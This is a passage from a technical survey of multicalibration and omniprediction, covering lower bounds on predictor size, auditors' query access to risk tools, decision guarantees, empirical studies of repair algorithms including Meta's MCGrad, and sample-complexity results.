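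### How large must the predictor be?

The repair algorithm for multicalibration works at every level of access, because a test that needs to query the predictor can query the current version. But the size of the resulting predictor depends on the level of access. Dwork and colleagues measure size by the number of elementary operations, or gates, in a circuit that computes the scores. In the table, s is the size of each test, q is the number of queries it makes, and d is the number of bits that describe a person. The O notation leaves out constant factors.

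| What the auditor sees | Related guarantee | Predictor size that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Multiaccuracy | O(s/ε²) |
| Outcomes and scores | Multicalibration | O(s/ε²) |
| Also answers to queries | Stronger than multicalibration | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Also the program | At least as strong as with queries | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The bound for code access covers tests of size polynomial in d and the length of the program. None of the four bounds depends on how complicated the real world is.

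When the auditor sees outcomes and scores, each repair adds two copies of one test to the predictor, one for each possible outcome, plus a little arithmetic. There are at most O(1/ε²) repairs for a tolerance of ε, so with tests of size s the predictor's size grows in proportion to s/ε². With tests of 1,000 gates and a tolerance of 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000 gates. The tests also need the patient's current score, which the predictor has already computed.

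The predictor's growth can't be limited this way when the test queries it about other patients, because each answer requires a separate run of the current predictor on a different input. The new predictor contains two copies of the test, which make q queries each, and it also needs the current score, so it must contain 2q + 1 copies of the old predictor. With ten queries per test, the predictor grows about 21-fold at each repair, and ten repairs multiply its size by about 17 trillion.

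Dwork and colleagues give evidence that in some cases no construction can avoid this growth. Their main lower bound rests on an assumption about counting k-cliques, which are sets of k points in a network that all have direct links to one another. The assumption is that any algorithm for counting them in a network of n points, even a randomized one, needs time of at least n raised to a power proportional to k. Researchers have studied the problem heavily and believe this, but nobody has proved it.

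In the construction, the individuals are networks and the outcomes are yes/no facts derived from their clique counts. For some networks the outcome concerns triangles, for others cliques of four points, and so on up to k. A test can check the triangle outcomes by counting triangles itself. To check the outcomes for four-point cliques, it queries the predictor about triangles among each point's neighbours, adds up the counts and divides by four. The predictor's outputs for these queries are reliable if it has passed the triangle test. The test for five-point cliques uses the predictor's outputs for four-point cliques in the same way.

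Every test takes little compute, but a predictor that passes all of them must be able to solve the hardest problem in the chain. For networks of d points, the tests take roughly d³ steps and make roughly d queries, while the predictor needs time of about d to a power proportional to k. The predictor's scores are only probabilities and can be wrong on some networks, so Dwork and colleagues use known techniques for recovering reliable counts from answers that are right for most inputs.

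This lower bound holds at a tolerance of 1/(100k), so the exponent in the predictor's running time grows in proportion to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the upper bound. Some exponential growth is therefore unavoidable if the assumption holds, but the exact amount is open. Dwork and colleagues also prove a weaker lower bound from a milder assumption, that computers with limited memory but unlimited time can solve some problems that no fast randomised algorithm can. This weaker bound applies only at much smaller tolerances, and to populations that nobody could sample efficiently. Both lower bounds also apply to code access, because a test that has the program can run it to answer its own queries.

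### Should auditors be able to query risk tools?

Dwork and colleagues conclude from these results that auditors of risk tools, which American courts often use, should "at the very least" be able to query the tools instead of only seeing past predictions. They describe the lower bound as the first scientific grounds for what had been a political argument.

For any population and any limit on test size, some fairly small predictor passes every test that uses only past files and scores. If the assumption about cliques holds, no predictor that small can pass the tests that query it in the clique population. An auditor who sees only past files and scores will therefore approve some predictor that an equally powerful auditor could catch by querying it.

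Suppose, in a more ordinary example from medicine, that changing only the hospital's name would lower the score by more than 0.1 for 20% of patients, and that these patients survive at a rate of 0.6 although their scores average 0.5. A test that queries the program with a different hospital name can identify these patients and achieve an advantage of 0.02. A board with only past files may have no practical way to identify them, because who belongs to the group depends on scores that the program never issued.

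The clique population is highly artificial, however. Its outcomes are hard to predict because the answer for one network follows from the answers for many others. Dwork and colleagues offer no evidence that survival, repayment or reoffending has this structure, and their argument includes no audit of a real tool. They prove that query access can be decisive, but they do not show how often this happens in practice.

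Suppose auditors may question the program for as long as they like, but only before they see any files, and must then record what they learned in a note of t bits. Dwork and colleagues prove that this detects nothing that tests on files and scores alone could not, if the class of tests is large enough. There are only 2^t possible notes, and for each one there is a test of the same size with the note built in. With a 20-bit note, each original test becomes about a million tests. Advance questioning can still save an auditor from searching through them, but only choosing queries after opening a file adds detecting power. A regulator who wants that power would have to give auditors the files and a working copy of the program at the same time.

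Query access adds most when the program is too large to reproduce inside a test. If the program is a points formula with ten inputs, an auditor can probably reconstruct it from past scores and then calculate any other patient's score without querying it.

The lower bound also implies that in some populations no predictor of reasonable size can pass every query test that takes little compute. A rule requiring risk tools to pass all such tests could therefore be impossible to meet. The results support giving auditors the right to query a tool and investigate what they find, which is a weaker demand than requiring the tool to pass every query test.

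### Outcomes beyond yes and no

A single probability describes the whole distribution of a yes/no outcome, but one number is not enough for, say, the length of a hospital stay. If a program predicts an average stay of ten days, the patient could be certain to stay ten days, or equally likely to stay zero or twenty. Simulating the outcome requires choosing between these distributions, and a test for stays longer than fifteen days would tell them apart.

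Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bernoulli*, therefore give several definitions of outcome indistinguishability for outcomes with many possible values. Some apply to predictors that specify each person's full distribution of outcomes, and others to predictors that give only summary statistics such as the mean and variance. They provide algorithms for learning such predictors and find that the equivalence with multicalibration still holds, though in a subtler form than for yes/no outcomes.

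Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, extend outcome indistinguishability to data that arrive one item at a time, with no assumption about where the data come from. At each step, the algorithm receives some information, produces a probability distribution over possible outcomes, and then learns the actual outcome, which an adversary may have chosen. For each test, the gap between its average value on the real outcomes and its expected average on simulated ones is at most proportional to 1/√T after T steps. Earlier methods either handled only yes/no outcomes or had to go through the tests one by one. The new algorithm works for certain infinite classes of tests, and its running time per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps so far.

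The name comes from defensive forecasting, a method that treats prediction as a game. The algorithm chooses each distribution so that its record will do well on the tests whatever outcome occurs, without trying to guess the true source of the data. This is a strong guarantee against an adversary who controls the outcomes, but it covers only the tests. Farina and Perdomo state that the distributions need not be close to any true one.

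One example is text, where the outcome at each step is the next token (a word or part of a word) and the information is all the text so far. The tests are linear functions of a numerical summary of that text, which an existing language model can supply. If the summaries and the test's weights have length at most 1, the average gap is at most 4/√T, which is 0.04 after 10,000 tokens and 0.004 after a million. These tests are much weaker than a human reader. The example also covers only one token at a time, with the real text as context, whereas a language model writing a whole passage builds on its own earlier tokens.

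In another example, the algorithm forecasts each day's rainfall in all 50 American states together. Its tests check each state's average rainfall, given the available information, and the relationship between each pair of states, such as the tendency for a storm in Massachusetts to come with rain in Rhode Island. They also check that forecast errors do not vary systematically with the forecasts themselves. Yet each day's simulated rainfall takes one of only 51 combinations of values. The tests cannot detect this because they use only averages and products of pairs of values. A test that had the list of 51 combinations could tell simulated days from real ones almost every time.

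## What does the guarantee give someone who optimises against the predictions?

How much a gap in the tests matters, such as the one in the rainfall example, depends on how people use the forecasts. A lender or a clinic uses scores to choose the action with the best expected result. If the scores overstate the results of some actions and understate those of others, the lender or clinic will tend to pick the overstated ones, so the results fall short of the predictions even when the errors average out to zero.

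### One predictor for many decisions

A loss function ℓ(y, t) measures how bad it is to take action t when the outcome is y. Decisions based on the same score can have very different loss functions. Gopalan and colleagues (2021) give the example of an infectious disease, where deciding whether someone may go for a stroll is different from deciding whether they may work in a nursing home. People usually train a separate model for each loss function, which is impossible if nobody knows the loss function yet.

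If the outcome y is 1 with probability p, the expected loss of action t is p · ℓ(1, t) + (1 − p) · ℓ(0, t). Let k_ℓ(p) be the action that minimises this. For the squared loss (y − t)², the best action is p itself. For the absolute loss |y − t|, it is 1 if p is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Computing k_ℓ(p) requires only ℓ and p, so someone who knew everybody's true probability could use the same list to minimise the expected value of any loss function.

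Nobody has that list, but a predictor can replace it if the aim is only to do as well as a limited set of rivals. These rivals form the benchmark class C, a set of rules c that each assign an action to every person. An omnipredictor for a family of loss functions, at tolerance ε, is a predictor p for which every ℓ in the family and every c in the class satisfy

E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε.

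The best rival can differ between loss functions, while the predictor stays the same. In one of Gopalan and colleagues' examples, two measurements x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.1 and 1, and the outcome has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Someone who should act when the probability exceeds 0.5 needs the rule x₁ > x₂, and someone who should act only above 0.8 needs x₁ > 4x₂. Neither rule can be recovered from the other, but an omnipredictor for the class containing x₁ and x₂ gives both people near-optimal decisions.

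The main theorem of Gopalan and colleagues (2021) shows that a predictor multicalibrated for a class C is an omnipredictor for C and a broad family of convex loss functions. A loss function is convex if the loss from the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses. The theorem also requires that the loss change by at most B times the change in the action. A predictor multicalibrated at tolerance α is then an omnipredictor at tolerance 2αB, plus a small extra term for some loss functions. For the squared loss, B is 2, so a multicalibration tolerance of 0.01 gives an omniprediction tolerance of 0.04.

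Among people who share a score v, a benchmark rule may choose different actions, but multicalibration makes those actions almost uncorrelated with outcomes. The rule's average action is therefore nearly the same for those who have the outcome and those who do not. With a convex loss function, varying the action around that average cannot reduce the loss, so giving everyone the average action adds almost nothing to it. A fraction v of these people have the outcome, so no single action has a lower average loss for them than k_ℓ(v).

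### A proof through simulated outcomes

Gopalan and colleagues (2022) found a more direct argument, which uses the simulated outcomes ỹ from outcome indistinguishability. Decision outcome indistinguishability requires the loss from the chosen action k_ℓ(p(x)) to be about the same on real and simulated outcomes, for every loss function in the family. Hypothesis outcome indistinguishability requires the same for the loss from every benchmark rule c. The proof assumes that both conditions hold, at tolerances β and γ, and has three steps.

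1. The chosen action's real loss is close to its simulated loss: E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, k_ℓ(p(x)))] + β.
2. No rule does better in simulation, because there p(x) is the true probability and k_ℓ(p(x)) is the best response to it: E[ℓ(ỹ, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, c(x))].
3. The benchmark rule's simulated loss is close to its real loss: E[ℓ(ỹ, c(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + γ.

Together these give the omniprediction inequality with ε = β + γ. The two conditions above also imply loss outcome indistinguishability (loss OI), which requires the average gap between the two losses, ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x))), to be the same on real and simulated outcomes, within ε. The average gap is never negative in simulation, so it is at least −ε on real outcomes, which is the omniprediction inequality again.

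Both conditions turn out to be tests of the familiar kind. Let ∂ℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the difference that the outcome makes to someone who has taken action t. For any rule t(x), the real loss minus the simulated loss is

E[∂ℓ(t(x)) · (y − p(x))].

This is the discrepancy of the test ∂ℓ(t(x)). If the action t(x) is k_ℓ(p(x)), the test depends only on the score, so calibration guarantees that it passes. If the action is c(x), the test depends only on the person, so the predictor must be multiaccurate for a class that contains ∂ℓ(c(x)) for every loss function ℓ and benchmark rule c.

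How demanding this is depends on the loss functions. For the squared loss, ∂ℓ(t) = 1 − 2t, so the derived tests are weighted sums of a benchmark rule and a constant, and multiaccuracy for C covers them if C contains the constant. The same holds for the loss functions of logistic regression and related models. If the benchmark rules are yes/no, it holds for every bounded loss function, convex or not, because ∂ℓ(c(x)) then takes only two values. Calibrated multiaccuracy is enough in these cases. For the loss |y − t|⁴, the derived tests involve the square and cube of c(x), and Gopalan and colleagues (2022) show that even multicalibration for C does not guarantee loss OI, although it does guarantee omniprediction.

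The natural shortcut of fitting a regression and then recalibrating it with a single increasing curve provably cannot achieve calibrated multiaccuracy in general, whatever regression weights and curve are chosen.

### What an optimiser earns in the four cells

Suppose a provider in the four-cell population decides whom to serve. It earns 1 for each person served who has the outcome, loses 1 for each person served who does not, and gets 0 for anyone it turns away. Serving a person with score p has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, so the provider serves people with scores above 0.5. The promised payoff is the average payoff across the whole population under simulated outcomes, and the delivered payoff is the same average under real outcomes.

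| Score where A = B | Score where A ≠ B | People served | Promised payoff | Delivered payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | A = B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | A = B | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | A ≠ B | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In the first row, the scores are the true rates. Out of 1,000 people, the provider serves 500, of whom 300 have the outcome and 200 do not. It earns 100, or 0.1 per person, as promised. No rule based on A and B does better, because serving anyone the provider turns away would lose it 0.2 on average. The provider can use the same scores if its costs change. If it loses only 0.5 on each failure, the cut-off falls to 1/3, it serves everybody, and the promised and delivered payoffs are both 0.25.

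The last row has the scores reversed. They are not calibrated, so decision outcome indistinguishability fails and the provider loses the amount it expected to earn. The second row has the repair algorithm's final scores with a tolerance and step of 0.05. The group served has a discrepancy of 0.025, and the outcome changes the payoff by 2, so the promised payoff is off by 0.05. In general, with payoffs of +1 and −1, a tolerance of ε on the tests keeps the delivered payoff within 2ε of the promised one.

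That bound holds for every rule in the class at once, which protects an optimiser. Suppose the provider compares 1,000 rules and adopts the one with the highest predicted payoff. Ordinary noisy estimates probably overstate the winning rule's payoff, and comparing more rules makes this worse. With this bound, a longer search can still find the rule with the largest error, but that error is at most 2ε if all the rules are in the class. The provider can also pick its cut-off or change its payoffs after seeing the scores, because calibration covers every bounded function of the score.

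The protection covers only rules in the class. With a constant score of 0.5, every rule has a predicted payoff of 0. But the rule of serving people whose attributes differ, which is outside the single-attribute class, has an actual payoff of −0.1. The argument also assumes that serving people does not change their outcomes, which is often false.

### Cut-off rules and non-convex losses

The guarantee from multicalibration is weaker than it may look, because the class of tests often excludes rules that people use as benchmarks. Lenders, for example, commonly add up points for several characteristics and approve everyone above a cut-off. The points total is linear in the characteristics, but the approval rule is a threshold of that total.

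Gopalan and colleagues (2021) show that this difference matters, using an example with three independent yes/no attributes, each equal to 1 for half the population. The outcome occurs exactly when an even number of them equal 1. As in the earlier three-attribute example, a constant score of 0.5 passes every single-attribute test, so it is perfectly multicalibrated for all linear functions. But the rule "predict yes if at least two attributes equal 1" is wrong for only a quarter of the population, while any prediction based on a constant score is wrong for half. Under the provider's payoffs, the rule earns 0.25 per person and the constant score earns nothing.

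The same result holds with the original benchmark class if the loss function is changed to |y − 1(t ≥ 0)|, where 1(t ≥ 0) is 1 if t is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. This loss function turns any linear benchmark into a cut-off rule. It is not convex, so the proof step that replaced varying actions with their average no longer works.

Adding the cut-off rules to the class of tests remedies both failures. Casacuberta and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that a predictor multicalibrated for thresholds of C is an omnipredictor for C under a much larger family of loss functions, including all that are convex and all that have a limited rate of change. The auditor then has to search the larger class of tests, which can be a much harder learning problem.

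### Rivals who change rules at every score

Calibrated multiaccuracy covers rules that use only the score and benchmark rules that use only the person's characteristics, but not rules that combine the two. In the earlier example with groups G and H, half of each group had a score of 0.4 and half had 0.6. The outcome rate in G was 0.5 at both scores, while in H it was 0.3 at the lower score and 0.7 at the higher. Suppose the provider, with its original payoffs of +1 and −1, serves only members of G with a score of 0.6, perhaps because it operates only in G's neighbourhood. Its predicted payoff is 0.05 per head of the whole population, but its actual payoff is zero. Multicalibration on G would prevent this gap because it requires calibration among members of G with a score of 0.6.

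*Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and Reingold, 2023) defines a stronger guarantee for such cases, called swap omniprediction. An adversary sees the predictor and chooses a separate loss function and benchmark rule for each score. The predictor must do nearly as well as these rules on average over the scores. The name comes from online learning, where a learner has no "swap regret" if it could not have done better by replacing every instance of one choice with another.

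The predictor for G and H fails this standard. Suppose the benchmark rules are to serve everybody, nobody, G or H. The predictor satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy exactly, so it is a perfect omnipredictor against any one of these rules and any one payoff. Now suppose the adversary sets the cost of a failure at 0.8 for people with a score of 0.4 and at 1.2 for people with a score of 0.6.

- At a score of 0.4, serving someone has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.08, so the provider serves nobody. The adversary serves G, where the outcome rate is really 0.5, and earns 0.025 per head.
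- At a score of 0.6, the expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.12, so the provider serves everybody and earns 0.06 per head. The adversary serves only H and earns 0.085.

Overall, the adversary is ahead by 0.05 per person. The provider could have earned the same by using group membership as well as the score.

Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that, for convex loss functions, a predictor is a swap omnipredictor exactly when it is swap multicalibrated, meaning that it stays close to calibrated even when the auditor can use a different test at each score. Both properties are also equivalent to the squared-error check described earlier, in which no benchmark rule does noticeably better than the score among people with the same score. A predictor that passes this check therefore competes with the benchmark rules on every convex loss function. Foster and Vohra had already shown this in 1998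 for ordinary calibration, the special case in which the only rivals are other constant scores.

Swap multicalibration is a stronger guarantee than multicalibration but takes little extra work to achieve. The known algorithms for multicalibration already produce it because they search for violations one score at a time. Rounding the scores of any multicalibrated predictor also produces it, at a looser tolerance.

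### Good decisions from false forecasts

These results left open whether plain omniprediction requires any of the fairness conditions. Casacuberta and colleagues showed in October 2026 that an omnipredictor need not be multicalibrated, multiaccurate or calibrated, and that even its average score can be far from the average outcome.

The proof starts from the fact that moving a score towards the true probability never makes a decision worse. Suppose someone's true probability is 0.2 and their score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the provider's cut-off lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the change corrects a mistake. Otherwise the provider's decision stays the same. The same holds for any loss function, so an omnipredictor remains one when any of its scores move towards the true probabilities without passing them. A builder can therefore correct every score that is too low, leave every score that is too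 high, and still have an omnipredictor.

Suppose, in a more extreme version of the four cells, that everyone whose attributes match has the outcome and nobody else does. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for single-attribute rules, so it is an omnipredictor against them. Raising the score to 1 where the attributes match, and leaving it at 0.5 where they differ, gives a new predictor that is still a perfect omnipredictor against those rules, and no individual's score is further from the truth than before. But the average score is now 0.75, while the outcome rate is 0.5. The constant score was right on average only because its underestimates and overestimates cancelled, and the change removed the underestimates.

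A provider that loses 0.5 on each failure has a cut-off of 1/3, so with these scores it serves everybody. The promised payoff is 0.625 per person, but the provider earns only 0.25. Omniprediction allows this gap because no single-attribute rule earns more than 0.25. Its definition compares the actual payoffs of different decisions with each other, not with the promised payoff, so the promised payoff can be wrong.

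A vendor could exploit this gap if a contract requires only that no benchmark rule beat the customer's decisions. It could meet that requirement with scores that predict two and a half times what the customer will earn. The vendor needs to know more than the benchmark rules can express, because it has to work out whose attributes match. More generally, Casacuberta and colleagues prove that an omnipredictor with an average error of at least 1/4 exists whenever some yes/no outcome is almost unpredictable for the benchmark class. For classes of rules with short descriptions, such outcomes exist as long as the population is varied enough. If the vendor must also compute the scores efficiently, the result for powerful classes rests on plausible but unproven assumptions. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such predictors, and most known methods for building omnipredictors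 rule them out by enforcing some form of calibration.

Loss OI does rule them out under two mild conditions. The loss function must have a neutral action, one whose loss is the same whatever the outcome, and the benchmark class must include every rule that takes the same action for everyone. For the provider, turning someone away is a neutral action because its payoff is always 0. The rule of serving nobody therefore has payoff 0 on both real and simulated outcomes, so when the provider's decisions are compared with this rule, only the payoff from those decisions can differ between real and simulated outcomes. If loss OI holds at tolerance α, the promised and delivered payoffs are within α of each other, which is decision outcome indistinguishability. Combining this with the comparison to any other benchmark rule gives hypothesis outcome indistinguishability at tolerance 2α. Loss OI is thus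 equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy, up to constant factors in the tolerance.

The table lists established results for convex loss functions. Swap loss OI is loss OI with a loss function and a benchmark rule chosen separately for each score. The derived tests are the functions ∂ℓ(c(x)).

| Guarantee for the decision-maker | Condition on the predictor | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
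| Omniprediction | Multicalibration for C | Sufficient but not necessary |
| Loss OI | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for the derived tests | Sufficient, and a form limited to the chosen loss functions is necessary |
| Swap omniprediction | Swap multicalibration for C | Equivalent |
| Swap loss OI | Swap multicalibration for the derived tests | Equivalent |

Loss OI requires calibration only for the loss functions in the family, so a customer has to check that the family includes its own. For the provider with payoffs of +1 and −1, it requires only that scores match outcomes on average among the people served. Suppose half of those people have a score of 0.7 and half have 0.9, but the outcome rate is 0.8 in both halves. The provider gets the average payoff that the scores predict. A second customer, who gains 1 on each success and loses 5 on each failure, has a cut-off of 5/6 and serves only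 the people with a score of 0.9. The scores predict an average gain of 0.4 per person served, but this customer loses 0.2 per person instead.

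## Does it help on real data, and what does it cost?

The payoff guarantees in the last section hold only at the tolerance a predictor reaches, and a builder has a limited number of records with which to reach it. Repair usually needs records that the original model did not train on, which leaves fewer for training. Its value depends on how far ordinary models are from multicalibration to begin with, and on whether repair gains more than training on those records would have.

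### When ordinary training comes close

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets for *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* Five of the datasets were tables covering income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical visits, with about 10,000 to 200,000 records each. The other four contained text or images. For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as black women or married people over 60, and left out any group that made up less than 0.5% of the data.

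They compared ordinary training with two additions to it, a standard recalibration and a multicalibration repair. The standard recalibration is isotonic regression, which passes every score through the same increasing curve regardless of group. The repair is the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Their main measure was worst-group error, the largest calibration error in any of the chosen groups on fresh data. The table gives their results for the medical survey MEPS.

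| Model | Accuracy before repair | Worst-group error, ordinary training | With isotonic regression | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 86.4% | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 86.6% | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 86.3% | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 85.0% | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 85.7% | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
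| Naive Bayes | 71.4% | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

Repair did not help the neural network, logistic regression or the random forest, whose scores were already fairly well calibrated. A newer repair algorithm reduced the neural network's worst-group error to 0.076, but the drop is within the variation between runs. Repair helped the decision tree, the support vector machine and naive Bayes, which tend to produce poor probabilities. It almost always cut their worst-group error by 0.05 or more across the five tables, though isotonic regression often did nearly as well.

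Repair improved the better-calibrated models by at most 0.01 on the income, marketing and credit data, but by 0.03 to 0.07 on the mortgage data. There was more room for improvement on text and images, where repair lowered the worst-group error in five of six combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02 on images of lymph-node tissue. But isotonic regression also helped in four of the six, and on a dataset of online comments its error was 0.032, compared with 0.043 for repair.

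The best settings for the repair algorithms varied so much between models and datasets that finding them could take hours. Reusing the training records for the repair usually did not help, and on the credit data it often increased the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1.

These results concern groups named in advance. Hansen and colleagues repeated the tabular experiments with a second set of groups and reached largely the same conclusions, but both sets are the kind of short list that a large class of tests is supposed to replace.

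### Repair at Meta's scale

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Meta, tested against many more groups. They observe that engineers struggle to say which groups need protection, so their method needs only a list of features. It trains an ensemble of small decision trees to correct the existing model. The trees also take the model's current score as an input, so a tree can isolate a region such as "women over 60 with scores near 0.3". Each round uses the corrected scores from the previous one, and training stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

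The public benchmarks covered 11 datasets with 11,079 to 3.2 million records, and logistic regression supplied the original scores. The team formed many groups by combining features and measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of them. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the original repair algorithm. On the short lists of groups from the earlier study, the average reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original repair algorithm.

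Tax and colleagues conclude that their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues on how competitive isotonic regression is and on the trade-off with predictive performance. The conflict is smaller than it looks. On the medical and credit data, which both studies used, MCGrad reduced the measure by only 2.8% and 4%, so both studies found little to repair. The studies also use different measures. Tax and colleagues measure strength of evidence, which grows with the square root of the number of records, so the same miscalibration would score about 17 times higher on their largest dataset than on their smallest. A 93% reduction on 3.2 million records may therefore correct an error that was already small. The original scores also came from logistic regression, so some of the gain probably reflects the extra power of decision trees.

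Meta's live tests used a stronger baseline. On one internal platform, the team took 27 boosted decision tree models that already had Platt scaling, another recalibration that uses a single curve, and split live traffic between each model and a version with MCGrad. The MCGrad version performed better by a statistically significant margin in 24 cases, and Meta adopted it. In those cases, its scores also ranked people better. A single increasing curve cannot change a ranking, so MCGrad must have found predictive patterns that the original models had missed.

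The team also compared 120 production models offline, with and without MCGrad, on a second platform. Log loss, an error measure that heavily punishes confident mistakes, improved for 88.7% of them. The median improvement was 1.39%, and the median calibration error over the whole population fell by 54%. In a later batch of 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3%, with a median of 0.86%, but calibration error rose by at least 26% for one model in ten. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blame mistakes by engineers, such as training and test data from different populations. That is a fair explanation, but people who deploy models make such mistakes too, and populations also change on their own.

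These production figures cover overall error, ranking and calibration, not calibration within groups. They are good evidence that repair can be commercially worthwhile, but only indirect evidence that it protects subgroups. The team that built the method also evaluated it.

### Does the boosting converge?

Each round of MCGrad changes the scores and can create new errors, as in the original repair algorithm. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that over T rounds, the smallest change between successive rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T. A small change implies a small multicalibration error on the training data. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof requires each round to find nearly the best combination of trees and, for yes/no outcomes, the scores to stay away from 0 and 1.

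The bound for new people is much weaker. With p possible trees and n records, the error is at most proportional to (p/n)^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many records. The bound also assumes that a tree's output changes smoothly with the score, but real trees jump at each split. With enough rounds, the method overfits the sample, and the experiments confirm that it needs early stopping.

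Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, describe the earlier guarantees for this method as averages over the tests, and prove one that holds for the worst test. This matters if somebody wants to hide an error, because the average can be good even when one test fails badly. Their result requires trees flexible enough to correct each group separately within each narrow range of scores. The builder must also round the final scores, because otherwise almost nobody shares a score and the calibration error can be arbitrarily large.

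### Confidence scores for language models

A language model's answers don't fall into obvious demographic groups, but its reliability varies with the question. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues give the example of a model that is right about the capitals of American states and wrong about citations for theorems (*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, 2024). A confidence score can be calibrated over both kinds of question together but still be too low for capitals and too high for citations.

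They grouped the questions by clustering their embeddings (the numerical summaries that a model computes from text) and by asking the language model yes/no questions about each prompt. Repair then adjusted the probability that an answer was correct, using a set of answers that people had already labelled. The standard algorithm overfitted because some combinations of group and score contained very few examples. One remedy was to correct all the answers in a group that scored below (or above) some value, instead of only those with one exact score, so that each correction was estimated from more examples. They report substantial improvements over existing methods in both calibration and accuracy on several question-answering datasets.

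The language models in that work are now several generations old, so its figures are no guide to current systems. Later papers have kept using the technique. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) applies multicalibration to scores for detecting fabricated answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to language models that choose the better of two responses, and corrects their stated confidence for biases that nobody has listed. The method uses a numerical representation of each comparison. It bounds the remaining bias for any group whose pattern of errors can be recovered from that representation, but doesn't protect against biases that the representation fails to capture. The correction can also reverse some of the judge's choices. The paper proves that accuracy still improves if the confidence gained on those choices outweighs the calibration error the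 method allows.

### The price in data

The number of records needed to achieve multicalibration within tolerance ε on new people grows as about 1/ε³ for the best possible algorithm, when the number of groups is neither tiny nor enormous relative to 1/ε. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, credit Collina and colleagues with establishing this rate earlier in 2026, including the lower bound, which shows that no algorithm can do better.

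Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a tolerance of 0.1 requires 1,000 records and a tolerance of 0.05 requires 8,000. Reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the number from one million to eight million. The table compares this growth rate with others.

| Goal | Records grow as | Halving the tolerance multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a fixed list of tests on person and score | 1/ε² | 4 |
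| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 8 |
| Multicalibration, standard boosting | About 1/ε⁴ | 16 |
| Multicalibration without randomness, before June 2026 | About 1/ε⁶ | 64 |

Multicalibration needs more data than a fixed list of tests because the auditor can choose the sign of a test separately at each score. If scores are multiples of ε, there are about 1/ε of them, so each group has 2^(1/ε) possible tests. The number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so choosing the signs adds one factor of 1/ε. Adding groups takes little extra data for the same reason. Under the formula (1/ε + log|G|)/ε² for |G| groups, going from a thousand groups to a million at a tolerance of ε = 0.05 increases the data needed by only about a quarter.

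The original repair algorithm, which reuses one sample for many checks, needs far more data. Hansen and colleagues put its requirement at about 1/(α⁴λ^1.5) records, where α is the allowed error and λ is the width of the score intervals. With both at 0.1, that is about 316,000 records, ignoring constant factors, and halving both multiplies the number by about 45.

Until June 2026, every method that reached the 1/ε³ rate produced a randomised predictor, which can give two identical people different scores. Noarov and Roth show why the randomness is hard to remove. Suppose half the population always has the outcome, the other half never does, and everyone within a half has the same recorded characteristics. A randomised predictor gives people who have the outcome a score of 2/3 two times out of three and 1/3 otherwise, and reverses these chances for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated,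 since two-thirds of the people who score 2/3 have the outcome. But if everyone within a half must get the same score, either 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

They use the data to limit the randomness. For characteristics that appear often in the sample, the algorithm estimates the outcome rate and allows only scores close to it. For rare characteristics, it allows any score. It then draws the scores once and fixes them. This does little harm because scores for common characteristics had little room to vary, and each score for rare characteristics affects few people. The resulting predictor needs no more data than the randomised ones, up to logarithmic factors, and an auditor who checks the same person twice gets the same score.

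The same method produces omnipredictors, and the number of records it needs grows as about 1/ε² when the tests derived from the loss functions form a class of limited complexity. A builder whose customers only need good decisions can therefore use far fewer records than one who promises calibration within every group.

### What the lower bounds mean for small groups

Shortening the list of groups does not remove the need for large samples. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, prove lower bounds for predictors that report k linked properties of an outcome, such as its mean, variance and skewness. They construct a population with Q^k types of people, where Q is roughly 1/ε, and shift the last property of each type up or down by about 1/Q. Even with a small collection of groups, a multicalibrated predictor must get the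 direction of most of these shifts right. Detecting each shift takes about Q² observations, so detecting them across all Q^k types takes about Q^(k+2) observations.

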